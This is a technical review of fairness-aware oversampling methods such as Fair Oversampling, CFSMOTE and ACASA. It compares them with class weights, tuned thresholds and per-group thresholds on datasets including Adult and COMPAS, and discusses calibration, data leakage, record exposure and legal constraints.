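Fair Oversampling, which doesn't use situation testing, first works out how many examples each sex needs to equalise its two classes. On Adult, this is 12,654 for women and 12,814 for men. For the sex that needs fewer, it interpolates only between members of the same cell. For the other, it looks for neighbours in the whole rare class, so on Adult some synthetic men lie between a man and a woman. Dablain and colleagues found that this reduced bias, and they suggest that it blurs the difference between the sexes. However, their pseudocode restricts the neighbours to one sex in both cases, so following it would produce a slightly different method.

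| Dataset and learner | Balanced accuracy: SMOTE → Fair Oversampling | Equal opportunity gap | False positive rate gap | Fair Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, support vector machine | 80.4% → 79.4% | 32.6 → 6.0 | 29.3 → 2.5 | 0.55 → 0.76 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 76.0% → 73.5% | 27.0 → 1.5 | 37.8 → 1.6 | 0.51 → 0.72 |
| COMPAS, support vector machine | 67.0% → 66.8% | 25.2 → 2.2 | 18.4 → 2.7 | 0.52 → 0.65 |
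| COMPAS, logistic regression | 67.3% → 66.7% | 19.6 → 3.1 | 25.8 → 2.4 | 0.52 → 0.65 |
| German Credit, support vector machine | 70.6% → 70.0% | 2.5 → 4.6 | 8.1 → 1.7 | 0.67 → 0.68 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 71.6% → 71.4% | 10.5 → 7.1 | 6.9 → 4.1 | 0.65 → 0.67 |

In all six tests, Fair Oversampling has a lower balanced accuracy than SMOTE, by 0.1 to 2.4 points, and a higher one than the untreated classifier. The loss relative to SMOTE is largest on Adult, where women's and men's base rates differ most, as expected from the argument about thresholds. On Adult and COMPAS, both gaps shrink from roughly 20–40 points to 6 or less. The changes on German Credit are within the noise expected for a dataset with only 109 women in the rare class.

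Fair Utility, which multiplies balanced accuracy by one minus the average of the two gaps, improves every time. The formula fixes how balanced accuracy trades off against the gaps. At a balanced accuracy of 75% and an average gap of 10 points, narrowing the average gap by one point is worth about 0.8 points of balanced accuracy. SMOTE with logistic regression on Adult scores 0.51, barely above the 0.50 of a classifier that labels everyone negative, although its balanced accuracy is 76%. Whether the two should score so similarly depends on the use, and most readers would probably want to see balanced accuracy and the two gaps separately.

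The researchers also used Fair Oversampling to prepare data for learning algorithms that already include a fairness method. Exponentiated gradient reduction, which turns a fairness constraint into a series of weighted classification problems, had a balanced accuracy of 66.8% on Adult. Fair Oversampling raised it to 73.9% and left both gaps below 2 points. Adversarial debiasing trains the classifier against a second model, which is trained to infer a person's sex from the classifier's predictions. Fair Oversampling raised its balanced accuracy from 74.7% to 81.3% and narrowed its false positive rate gap from 6.6 to 2.4 points, but widened its equal opportunity gap from 5.3 to 11.0 points.

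### CFSMOTE on data streams

Lammers and colleagues adapted Fair-SMOTE to data streams. Their method, CFSMOTE (Continuous Fairness-aware Minority Oversampling Technique), works like this:

1. It stores recent examples in four windows, one for each group-class cell.
2. ADWIN, the drift detector that C-SMOTE also uses, monitors both the class labels and the protected attribute. If either changes, CFSMOTE discards older examples.
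3. When a cell's share falls below a minimum and every cell has at least ten real examples, CFSMOTE adds synthetic ones by interpolating within that cell.
4. Each example, real or synthetic, then undergoes situation testing. If the prediction changes when the protected attribute is switched, the classifier doesn't train on that example.

Lammers and colleagues compared CFSMOTE with C-SMOTE on ten shuffled streams from each of two datasets, using a Hoeffding adaptive tree as the classifier. The parity gap for CFSMOTE on KDD Census is calculated from the other figures.

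| Measure | Adult: C-SMOTE | Adult: CFSMOTE | KDD Census: C-SMOTE | KDD Census: CFSMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 78.4% | 76.1% | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| True positive rate | 80.1% | 73.9% | 72.6% | 80.5% |
| Statistical parity gap | 30.8 points | 20.2 points | 11.8 points | about 7.7 points |
| One minus disparate impact ratio | 63.5% | 49.0% | 44.3% | 27.5% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 12.2 points | 3.0 points | 9.0 points | 1.3 points |
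| False positive rate gap | 22.3 points | 12.4 points | 7.1 points | 3.3 points |

On Adult, every gap narrows and balanced accuracy falls by 2.3 points. Most of the improvement in equal opportunity comes from men doing worse, whichever sex the remaining 3-point gap favours. With C-SMOTE, the classifier identified about 82% of high-earning men and 70% of high-earning women. With CFSMOTE, the figures are about 74% and 71% if the gap favours men, or 73% and 76% if it favours women.

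On KDD Census, CFSMOTE improves on both aims, finding about 6 percentage points more of the high-earning men and 14 points more of the high-earning women than C-SMOTE. Lammers and colleagues suggest there is no trade-off when the classifier is complex enough to learn all the groups well. But C-SMOTE's true positive rate on this dataset also varied widely between shuffles, with a standard deviation of 6 points, so it may just have been a weak baseline. Plain accuracy still fell, from 84.3% to about 79.7%.

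C-SMOTE and CFSMOTE seem to aim for almost the same class balance, although C-SMOTE used a minimum ratio of 0.5 and CFSMOTE 0.245. C-SMOTE's ratio applies to the rare class, while CFSMOTE's seems to apply to each of four cells, one for each combination of group and class. The two positive cells, at 24.5% each, would then make up 49% of the data. If CFSMOTE's ratio instead compares a cell with the largest one, CFSMOTE balances the data much less, and the comparison partly measures how much each method oversampled.

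Lammers and colleagues also argue that CFSMOTE only preserves the disparity in the data, because its parity gaps are close to the 19.5 and 7.6 points in the labels. But splitting the parity gap as in the previous section shows that the resemblance on Adult is a coincidence. A classifier with the same balanced accuracy and equal error rates would have a parity gap of about 10 points. The other 10 arise because CFSMOTE produces false positives more often for low-earning men than for low-earning women.

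### Balancing or situation testing?

None of these studies runs Fair-SMOTE or CFSMOTE with one step switched off, so none measures how much each step contributes. The available evidence suggests that balancing contributes more than situation testing. Fair Oversampling has no situation testing, but on Adult with logistic regression its equal opportunity gap of 1.5 points and balanced accuracy of 73.5% are almost the same as Fair-SMOTE's 2 points and 73%. Fairway deletes ambiguous rows without balancing the cells. It closes the gap too, but finds only a quarter of the high earners. Because Fairway also tunes the learner, that result can't be attributed only to the lack of balancing.

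CFSMOTE's results suggest that situation testing had little direct dependence on sex to correct. Lammers and colleagues measured how much predictions depend on the recorded sex itself and found only 1.1% for C-SMOTE on Adult, even though its parity gap was 30.8 points. Almost all of that gap must come from other features related to sex, such as the family column, which stay the same when the recorded sex is switched.

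Balancing classes within each group doesn't always have much effect. In a test described earlier, boosted trees on Adult barely changed after SMOTE-NC balanced the classes within each sex. Boosted trees also respond weakly to plain SMOTE, so how much balancing within groups helps probably depends on how strongly the learner reacts to class proportions.

### When equal cells provably help

In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Zhengchi Ma, Kaifeng Zhang and Anru Zhang (2026) work out why imbalance produces an equal opportunity gap and when making every combination of group and class the same size reduces it. Their classifier doesn't use group membership, so it applies the same rule to both groups.

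The first cause is unequal base rates. Suppose an analyst could add real high-earning women to Adult until women had the same base rate as men. The probability of being a high earner would rise for everyone whose features are shared by high-earning women. Ma and colleagues prove that the odds grow by the factor

1 + (odds ratio − 1) × women's share of the high earners with those features

The odds ratio is men's odds of being a high earner divided by women's, which is 3.56 on Adult.

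| Women's share of high earners with these features | Odds multiplied by | A probability of 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 40% |
| 15% | 1.38 | 48% |
| 50% | 2.28 | 60% |
| 100% | 3.56 | 70% |

Nobody loses a positive prediction, and the people who gain one are mostly those whose features are typical of high-earning women. If women are over-represented among the high earners just below the old threshold, their true positive rate rises more than men's and the gap narrows. Ma and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the gap in the original classifier:

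gap ≥ κ × c ÷ (men's share of positives × women's share of positives) × ln(1 + (odds ratio − 1) × (women's share of positives + κ))

Here κ is the amount by which women's share of the high earners near the threshold exceeds their overall share, and c is the density of high earners there per unit of log-odds. With Adult's figures and invented values of κ = 0.10 and c = 0.15, different base rates account for a gap of at least 5.8 points.

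The second cause is unequal group size. Even if each group keeps its own distribution, a single rule for everyone fits the larger group better, and the gap grows at least in proportion to how far the larger group's share exceeds one half. This result needs the stronger condition that, just below the threshold, a member of the smaller group is more likely to be positive than a member of the larger group with the same features. Women's lower base rate in the Adult dataset makes this condition less likely to hold there.

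Making all four cells equal removes both causes and also balances the classes. Under the following conditions, Ma and colleagues prove that it narrows the equal opportunity gap, as long as the synthetic examples are accurate enough:

- Both base rates are at most one half.
- The group with the higher base rate makes up more than half of the negatives.
- Balancing doesn't overshoot, so the disadvantaged group's true positive rate doesn't end up above the other group's.
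- The disadvantaged group is over-represented among positives throughout a band below the threshold, and enough positives lie in that band.

Adult meets the first two conditions, because men have a higher base rate than women (30.4% versus 10.9%) and make up 61% of the low earners. German Credit fails the second condition if bad credit is the positive class, because women have the higher base rate but make up only 29% of the people with good credit.

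The last condition is the hardest to meet. On Adult, the band covers original probabilities from about 7% to 50%, and women have to be over-represented among the high earners at almost every combination of features within it. This can't hold if the classifier uses the family column, since almost everyone recorded as a "Husband" is a man. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so equal cells can still narrow the gap on Adult. They do in the experiments, though the theorem doesn't explain why.

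The theory also doesn't cover SMOTE. The proofs assume that the synthetic examples have nearly the same distribution as the real ones in their cell, but SMOTE places all its points on a finite number of line segments between real examples. The researchers say their experiments show only that SMOTE works in practice.

Even perfect synthetic data would not guarantee a gap of zero. Equalizing the cells changes how many high-earning women and men are in the training data, but not their features. If high-earning men have more of the features that the classifier associates with high income, they will still have a higher true positive rate. As the sample grows, the gap approaches that of the ideal classifier for equal cells. In general, no method can approach it faster than at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of real examples.

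Ma and colleagues also prove that training on equally sized cells gives nearly the lowest possible error in a population where all four cells are the same size. In that population, error is one minus the average of the balanced accuracies for women and men. On Adult, ordinary balanced accuracy gives high-earning women 15% of the weight for the positive class, while this average gives them half. Full balancing therefore targets a different measure, which weights women and men equally, and the conflict with ordinary balanced accuracy remains.

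### ACASA

Making every cell (a combination of group and class) the same size may not be best, so Ma and colleagues developed ACASA (Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation), which searches for the best amount of synthetic data to add to each cell.

1. Start with no synthetic examples, and measure the error and the equal opportunity gap by cross-validation on real data.
2. Try adding or removing a fixed amount of synthetic data in one cell at a time.
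3. Discard every option that raises the error by more than a set limit, such as one percentage point, compared with no synthetic data.
4. Choose the remaining option with the smallest gap, provided that it improves the gap by more than a minimum amount.
5. Repeat. If no single change helps enough, search nearby combinations of amounts, and stop if those don't help either.

The experiment used logistic regression on simulated data with 2,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in one group and 1,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in the other. The test set had 5,000 people in each combination of group and class, so accuracy on it equals balanced accuracy. ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE that creates more examples where the rare class is hard to learn. Reweighting gives real examples more weight instead of adding new ones. The results are averages over 200 runs.

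| Method | Equal opportunity gap | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 28.0 points | 61.9% |
| Equal cells, reweighting | 23.6 points | 73.5% |
| Equal cells, SMOTE | 21.4 points | 75.6% |
| Equal cells, ADASYN | 20.6 points | 75.8% |
| ACASA, reweighting | 16.7 points | 73.1% |
| ACASA, SMOTE | 14.5 points | 75.3% |
| ACASA, ADASYN | 15.3 points | 75.2% |

Using SMOTE to make every combination of group and class equal in size raises balanced accuracy by almost 14 points but still leaves a gap of 21 points between the groups, because the simulated positives in the two groups have quite different features. ACASA narrows the gap by another 7 points and lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.2 points. The comparison doesn't include a version of SMOTE that balances only the classes, so it can't show how much of the improvement over no treatment comes from taking account of groups.

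The researchers also used the COMPAS records, with reoffending as the positive class and sex as the protected attribute. Over 100 random splits of the data, equal cells narrowed the equal opportunity gap and ACASA narrowed it further, mostly in its first step. They allowed ACASA to lose up to 2.5 points of accuracy in cross-validation. When they then set separate thresholds for women and men to keep the gap within a limit, equal cells sometimes gave worse predictions than no treatment, while ACASA gave better ones.

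In the simulation, ACASA accepted any change that narrowed the measured gap by more than 0.3 points, but the smallest cell had only 1,000 people, so the standard error of its true positive rate could be as high as 1.6 points. Comparing options on the same people cancels part of this error, but in a dataset with only a few dozen rare examples in one group, the search could easily choose options because of random error.

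### Small cells and several protected attributes

Synthetic examples add no information that the real ones lack, so all these methods are limited by the combination of group and class with the fewest real examples. On a shuffled Adult stream, the tenth high-earning woman arrives after about 276 people. CFSMOTE can't start until then, and it has to create nearly 120 synthetic women from those ten to match the number of low-earning men. C-SMOTE can start after about 42 people. On KDD Census, where high-earning women are about 1.3% of the file, CFSMOTE can start only after roughly 750 people.

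Ma and colleagues simulated one group's positives becoming ever scarcer. Making every combination of group and class the same size kept the gap much smaller than no treatment over most of the range, but the results became unstable near the most extreme imbalance. Dablain and colleagues gradually reduced the size of the protected group, down to a tenth of its original size on the Adult dataset. Fair Oversampling kept the highest balanced accuracy and Fair Utility, but at high imbalance it no longer had the smallest gaps. They attribute this to the other methods predicting mostly the common class, which keeps gaps small but misses much of the rare class.

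Each additional protected attribute with two values doubles the number of cells. Chakraborty and colleagues balanced the Adult dataset by income, sex and race together, which makes eight cells. Logistic regression then had a balanced accuracy of about 73.5%, with equal opportunity gaps of 5 points for sex and 3 for race, down from 24 and 15. They didn't report gaps between combined groups, such as non-white women and white men, which can be wide even when the gaps for sex and race are small. CFSMOTE and the theory of Ma and colleagues handle only two groups.

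### Should the cells be equal?

Ma and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a cell may be small. If the data under-represent high-earning women, adding more of them corrects an error, and the right target is their share of the real population, not a quarter of the data. If high-earning women really are rare, making the cells equal deliberately misrepresents the population to change the classifier's behaviour, and the right amount of oversampling depends on how much accuracy the user is willing to give up for fairness.

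Equal group sizes may matter less than equal classes within each group. Fair Oversampling keeps the original ratio of women to men among low earners, and it does about as well as Fair-SMOTE on the Adult dataset while generating 16,600 fewer synthetic examples. Group size makes no difference to an ideal classifier that has sex as an input, but it matters when the classifier lacks that input or is too simple to learn a separate pattern for each group.

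As with plain SMOTE, the effect on women also depends on how the predictions are used. The rise in their false positive rate from 8% to 23% in the invented population helps them if a positive prediction leads to a job interview, but harms them if it leads to a fraud investigation.

### Independent tests

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, compared 17 fairness methods, including Fair-SMOTE, on eight prediction tasks from five datasets. They used eleven measures of performance and four of fairness, partly because earlier studies had relied on only one or two performance measures. Overall, performance fell significantly in 53% of cases and fairness improved significantly in 46%. In 25% of cases, both got worse. The best method gave the best trade-off between performance and fairness in only 30%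 of cases. These totals cover all 17 methods, so they are weak evidence about Fair-SMOTE in particular, but they are a reason to doubt that any method avoids the trade-off everywhere.

Chen and colleagues also point out that separate tables for fairness and performance can't show whether a gap narrowed merely because the classifier became worse. A method called Fairea addresses this by replacing more and more of the untreated classifier's predictions with a single label, which narrows the gaps and lowers performance at the same time. A fairness method has to beat that baseline to count as useful.

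*Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) uses an extended version of this test, with fifteen pairs of fairness and performance measures. It grades a method as "win-win" if both improve, as "good" if fairness improves and the loss of performance is smaller than the baseline's, and as "inverted" if performance improves but fairness gets worse. The paper proposes a method that adjusts correlations in the training data and compares it with five others, including Fair-SMOTE. By these grades, plain SMOTE on Adult is usually inverted. Fair-SMOTE would be a win-win on Adult if performance is measured by balanced accuracy, but not if it is measured by plain accuracy.

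## Would a different remedy for imbalance serve both aims better?

Balancing each sex and class separately narrows the gaps, but it adds thousands of synthetic people to the training data. Two older remedies for class imbalance don't add any.

Class weights make errors on the rare class count for more during training. On Adult, the usual setting gives a high earner 3.18 times the weight of a low earner, which amounts to repeating each high earner that many times. To tune a threshold instead, the analyst trains on the original data without weights, scores people held back from training, and picks the cut-off that gives the highest balanced accuracy on them.

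For an ideal classifier, class weights, full oversampling and a tuned threshold all produce the same predictions, because each moves the cut-off to the share of positives. One can do better than another only because real classifiers are not ideal.

### How the remedies compare

Papers that propose new versions of SMOTE are a poor guide to which remedy works best. Intharah and colleagues collected the published scores from 29 of them, counting each pairing of a dataset and a measure as one comparison. Leaving out ties, the proposed method beat plain SMOTE in 79.0% of 1,395 comparisons. Of the 69 studies in their collection that propose a method, 68 report it as the best overall. But in about half of the studies, the researchers chose settings using the evaluation data, which favours whichever method they adjusted most. Only one of 71 studies compared its method with class weights, and three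 with a moved threshold. The study that included class weights, which had a preregistered protocol, found its new oversampler no better than class weights, repeating existing examples or no treatment.

The gains over SMOTE are smaller in tests run by people who aren't proposing a method of their own. A 2019 benchmark by Kovács, which the survey reviews, ran 85 oversamplers on 104 datasets. The best oversampler for each learner improved on SMOTE's area under the ROC curve by only 0.003 to 0.009. SMOTE clearly did better than leaving the data untreated (0.900 against 0.857 with a support vector machine), but the benchmark did not include a strong tree ensemble, class weights or a tuned threshold.

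Intharah and colleagues filled that gap with their own experiment on 110 mostly small datasets, using six learners and repeated cross-validation. They scored the results by the geometric mean of the true positive and true negative rates, which measures much the same thing as balanced accuracy. By this measure, SMOTE beat no treatment in 83.5% of 636 pairings of dataset and learner. By the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the decision threshold, it did so in 49.7%. The table gives the median difference from SMOTE in the geometric mean, in points.

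| Treatment | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | −4.6 | −4.2 |
| Random oversampling | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Class weights | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Tuned threshold | +3.9 | +4.0 |

Class weights improve balanced accuracy about as much as SMOTE does, and tuning the decision threshold improves it roughly twice as much. That makes sense if trees isolate the synthetic points and so respond only partly to balancing, while an analyst can move a threshold as far as they want. The threshold had an advantage because the researchers tuned it for balanced accuracy, the same measure they scored it by, but anyone who cares about balanced accuracy can do the same.

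The remedies differ less for logistic regression. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022) compared them in simulations and a case study on diagnosing ovarian cancer. Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE all improved the balance between sensitivity and specificity, but shifting the threshold gave similar results without resampling.

SMOTE can also make a strong model worse. Intharah and colleagues tested TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, on 38 tasks. SMOTE lowered its area under the ROC curve by a median of 0.017.

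Tuning a single threshold for balanced accuracy does not help with fairness. It takes no more account of sex than SMOTE does, and for an ideal classifier it leaves exactly the same gaps as SMOTE. With tree ensembles it may leave wider ones. In the experiments of Chakraborty and colleagues, SMOTE barely changed the random forest's false positive rate on Adult or the gaps between the sexes. Moving the threshold enough to change that rate would probably widen the false positive rate gap, as balancing did with simpler learners.

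Adjusting the threshold has one practical advantage for an auditor, because every gap at every cut-off can be calculated from a single trained model. Oversampling requires training a new model for each amount tested.

### Balanced training data inflate predicted risks

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 20 of every 100 people given a 20% risk turn out to be positive. Balancing spoils calibration because it makes positives far more common in the training data than in reality, so the model overstates most people's risk.

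Andersen and colleagues measured how balancing the classes affected predictions in their ten clinical datasets, which cover 605,842 patients. It worsened the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, raising it by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. It also did not improve the ranking of patients.

Resampling can badly damage predicted risks, as it did in their model for undiagnosed diabetes, which affects 4% of the people in that dataset. With boosted trees, the Brier score worsened from 0.027 to 0.043 after SMOTE and to 0.184 after random deletion. Both are worse than the 0.038 from giving everyone a risk of 4%. Andersen and colleagues recommend tuning the threshold instead, but they did not test this, and they tried only full balancing.

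Liu found a smaller effect for tree ensembles, using random forests and gradient boosting on five datasets with ten random seeds. The study measured expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into ten bands and averages the difference between the predicted and actual shares of positives, weighting each band by its number of people. The figures are in points.

| Treatment | Mean of five datasets | Adult |
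|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| SMOTE | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| Random oversampling | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Class weights | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Random undersampling | 18.6 | 12.3 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 2.5 | 1.1 |

Liu recommends class weights when an application needs calibrated probabilities, but on the Adult dataset they harmed calibration more than SMOTE did. Tuning the decision threshold does not harm calibration, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

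Platt scaling and isotonic regression recalibrate a model by using held-back data to learn a curve that turns its scores into realistic probabilities. Both worked well here, but Andersen and colleagues describe simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration could not fully correct the overestimated risks.

Recalibration also undoes much of what SMOTE is meant to achieve. In the tree study, SMOTE raised the F1 score from 0.530 to 0.546, and Platt scaling then lowered it to 0.511. Once the probabilities are realistic again, few people in a rare class have a predicted probability above 50%, so the analyst still has to lower the threshold. Liu did not recalibrate the models trained without SMOTE, so we can't tell whether SMOTE still helped after recalibration.

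### When one inflated model scores both groups

After the classes in Adult are fully balanced, an ideal classifier's score of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 23.9% for both women and men, so people with the same score still have the same risk.

The average overstatement still differs between the sexes, because women and men start with different risks. In the invented population used earlier, where the score separates the classes equally well in both sexes, the average predicted risk rises from 30% to 48% for men and from 11% to 22% for women. The overstatement is larger in points for men (17 against 11) and larger as a ratio for women (2.0 against 1.6). Someone who took these averages for actual risks would see a gap of 26 points between the sexes instead of 19.5.

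Balancing within each sex inflates a woman's score more than that of a man with the same true risk, so equal scores no longer mean equal risks. If a caseworker ranks people by their scores, this matters more than exaggerating everyone's risk uniformly. Fair-SMOTE and Fair Oversampling therefore reduce gaps in error rates partly by giving up calibration within groups, at least until someone recalibrates the scores separately for each sex.

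These are calculations for an ideal classifier. No published study seems to have measured calibration by group before and after SMOTE, and real classifiers may not inflate women's and men's predicted risks by the same rule. Intharah and colleagues call the effect of oversampling on fairness unsettled, partly because miscalibration that differs by group could offset the reductions in disparity found in some medical studies.

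The closest evidence is about recalibration. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* (2026) compared calibration errors by sex, rural residence and residential instability. Platt scaling improved calibration overall but widened the differences between groups, because it applied one correction to everyone. Recalibrating separately for each group would avoid that, but the hospital would need to know each patient's group whenever it used the model.

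Oversampling can worsen disparities in the decisions as well. In *Does Data Balancing Improve Fairness Across Gender Groups?*, Tourt, Rebman and colleagues (2026) tested six resampling methods with logistic regression on highly imbalanced stroke data. The methods detected many more strokes but introduced significant gender disparities. This is one of the few results on a class much rarer than the high earners in the Adult dataset.

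### Leaked, exposed and misplaced examples

Intharah and colleagues document four harms, including overestimated risk. In their PubMed search, nine of the 14 studies that measured calibration found it worse after oversampling.

Oversampling can also cause leakage. If an analyst oversamples before splitting the data, some synthetic points in the training data are made from test examples, which inflates the test results. All eight studies that measured leakage found this inflation. In research on predicting preterm birth, more than 20 studies had near-perfect scores that fell sharply when other researchers split the data first. The survey estimates that 37% of SMOTE applications make this mistake. Any fairness gap calculated on such a test set is as unreliable as the accuracy.

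Publishing oversampled data can also expose real people. Each synthetic record lies on a straight line between two real ones, so when three records lie on one line, the middle one is synthetic. Ganev and colleagues used this to separate real from synthetic records perfectly. They also recovered 85% of the real rare-class records on average from the synthetic records alone, by looking for points where several lines meet.

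The attack works best when the imbalance is large, because each real record is then an endpoint of more of the lines on which synthetic records lie. Balancing within groups probably makes the smallest cell more vulnerable. On the Adult dataset, Fair Oversampling creates about seven synthetic records for each real high-earning woman, while plain SMOTE creates about two. The attacks assume that no three real records lie on one line, which may not hold for features such as age in whole years.

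The evidence for the fourth harm is weaker because it comes from only one research group. Hassanat and colleagues hid part of the common class, oversampled the rest of the data, and found that many synthetic points labelled rare lay closer to the hidden common examples than to any real rare example.

Class weights and thresholds create no synthetic records, so they can't expose or misplace any. An analyst can still get misleadingly good results by tuning a threshold on the test data.

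### A separate threshold for each group

An analyst can also set a separate threshold for each group. Gittlin compared this with running SMOTE separately within each group, using Adult (with race as the protected attribute) and a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers (with sex). Gittlin chose the thresholds that maximised overall balanced accuracy on 12.5% of the training data. The last column gives balanced accuracy for the worst-served group.

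| Dataset and learner | No treatment | SMOTE | Separate thresholds | Worst-served group: SMOTE → thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 67.4% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 66.8% → 70.8% |
| Adult, gradient boosting | 79.6% | 80.2% | 83.6% | 77.4% → 75.3% |
| Credit default, logistic regression | 60.3% | 65.0% | 68.7% | 64.3% → 68.3% |
| Credit default, gradient boosting | 65.7% | 67.4% | 70.9% | 67.2% → 70.4% |

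The overall gains are consistent, but on the Adult dataset, SMOTE worked better than separate thresholds for the worst-off group with three of the seven learners. With one simple linear learner, separate thresholds cut that group's balanced accuracy from 55% to 50%, which is chance level.

The experiment doesn't include a single tuned threshold for comparison, so most of the gain may come from tuning any threshold. For an ideal classifier, one shared threshold gives the highest overall balanced accuracy. Gittlin also doesn't report gaps in error rates between groups, and higher balanced accuracy in the worst-served group doesn't guarantee smaller gaps.

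Separate thresholds are more useful when the analyst sets them to reduce a particular gap, as FABBOO does on data streams. Lammers and colleagues compared two versions of it, one tuned for statistical parity and one for equal opportunity, with their own CFSMOTE using a random forest of ten trees. Gaps are in points. The individual fairness score measures how much predictions depend on recorded sex when everything else about a person stays the same, and lower is better.

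| Measure | Adult: CFSMOTE | Adult: FABBOO, parity | Adult: FABBOO, equal opportunity | KDD Census: CFSMOTE | KDD Census: FABBOO, parity | KDD Census: FABBOO, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.2% | 76.8% | 78.8% | 83.0% | 80.3% | 80.7% |
| Statistical parity gap | 20.8 | 0.2 | 18.3 | 9.1 | 0.1 | 5.8 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 2.3 | 18.4 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
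| False positive rate gap | 11.2 | 9.4 | 8.5 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Individual fairness score | 3.3 | 30.3 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 11.3 | 4.3 |

On Adult, the parity version closes the gap between men and women in the rate of positive predictions but opens gaps in true and false positive rates. The published gaps are absolute values, but they are consistent with each other only if women have both the higher true positive rate and the higher false positive rate. In that case, FABBOO correctly identifies about 89% of high-earning women and 71% of high-earning men, and wrongly labels about 26% of low-earning women and 16% of low-earning men as high earners. This disadvantages high-earning men if being labelled a high earner brings a benefit, and low-earning women if it triggers a tax audit.

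Lammers and colleagues present CFSMOTE as avoiding this kind of trade-off, but it leaves a parity gap of 20.8 points, so it still makes a trade-off, though a different one.

The version of FABBOO tuned for equal opportunity is the better comparison, because that is the main gap CFSMOTE closes. On Adult, FABBOO's balanced accuracy is half a point lower than CFSMOTE's, and its gaps are slightly narrower on all three measures. On KDD Census, its balanced accuracy is 2.3 points lower and its gaps are much narrower. The two methods use different learners, so some of the difference in accuracy may be unrelated to fairness.

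CFSMOTE does better on the individual fairness score with either version. This is expected, because a rule with separate thresholds deliberately treats a woman and a man with identical scores differently. Experiments can't settle whether this counts against the rule, because people disagree about what fairness requires. Someone who thinks a decision should never depend on recorded sex will reject FABBOO however small its gaps are, while someone who thinks equally qualified women and men should have equal chances may accept it.

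### Which remedies need the protected attribute

Measuring the gaps always takes the protected attribute for at least a sample of people. The remedies differ in when else they use it.

| Remedy | During training or tuning | When making decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SMOTE, class weights, one tuned threshold | No | No |
| Fair Oversampling, Fair-SMOTE, CFSMOTE | Yes | Only if it is a feature of the classifier |
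| Separate thresholds, FABBOO | Yes | Yes |
| Recalibration by group | Yes | Yes |

Using the attribute only in training is not a reliable compromise. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, predicted in-hospital deaths among heart failure patients, using race to rebalance the training data but not as a feature. They gave the racial groups equal influence through weighting, repetition, SMOTE or a neural generator, but did not rebalance the classes. They trained on 43,663 hospital stays in Boston or 23,566 at Stanford, and tested on 37,008 later stays at Stanford.

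No method consistently improved the ranking of patients within groups. With logistic regression trained on the Boston data and a 50% threshold, weighting and repetition raised some groups' true positive rates by up to 3 points. The gain disappeared when the researchers tuned the threshold for accuracy. But when only about one patient in twenty dies, a model can be highly accurate while predicting almost no deaths. Without rebalancing, the models trained at Stanford found fewer than 5% of the deaths. Tuning the threshold for balanced accuracy might have led to a different result.

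Kumar and Rose's simulations suggest that rebalancing groups can help when the features predict the outcome differently in each group. In that case, weighting, repetition and SMOTE all improved the ranking in the under-represented group. When the features predicted the outcome in the same way in both groups, every method only added noise. Kumar and Rose suggest trying weighting and repetition before generating synthetic patients.

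The law may rule out some of these options. Since 1991, Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act has prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin on employment-related tests, which makes separate thresholds for hiring very risky. US credit rules also generally stop lenders from considering an applicant's race or sex. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This provision covers building and checking a system, but does not by itself permit different thresholds in decisions. Gittlin argues that tightly regulated access to such attributes would serve fairness better than a blanket ban. The experiment doesn't establish that the attribute was needed, because it didn't test a single well-tuned threshold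 for everyone.
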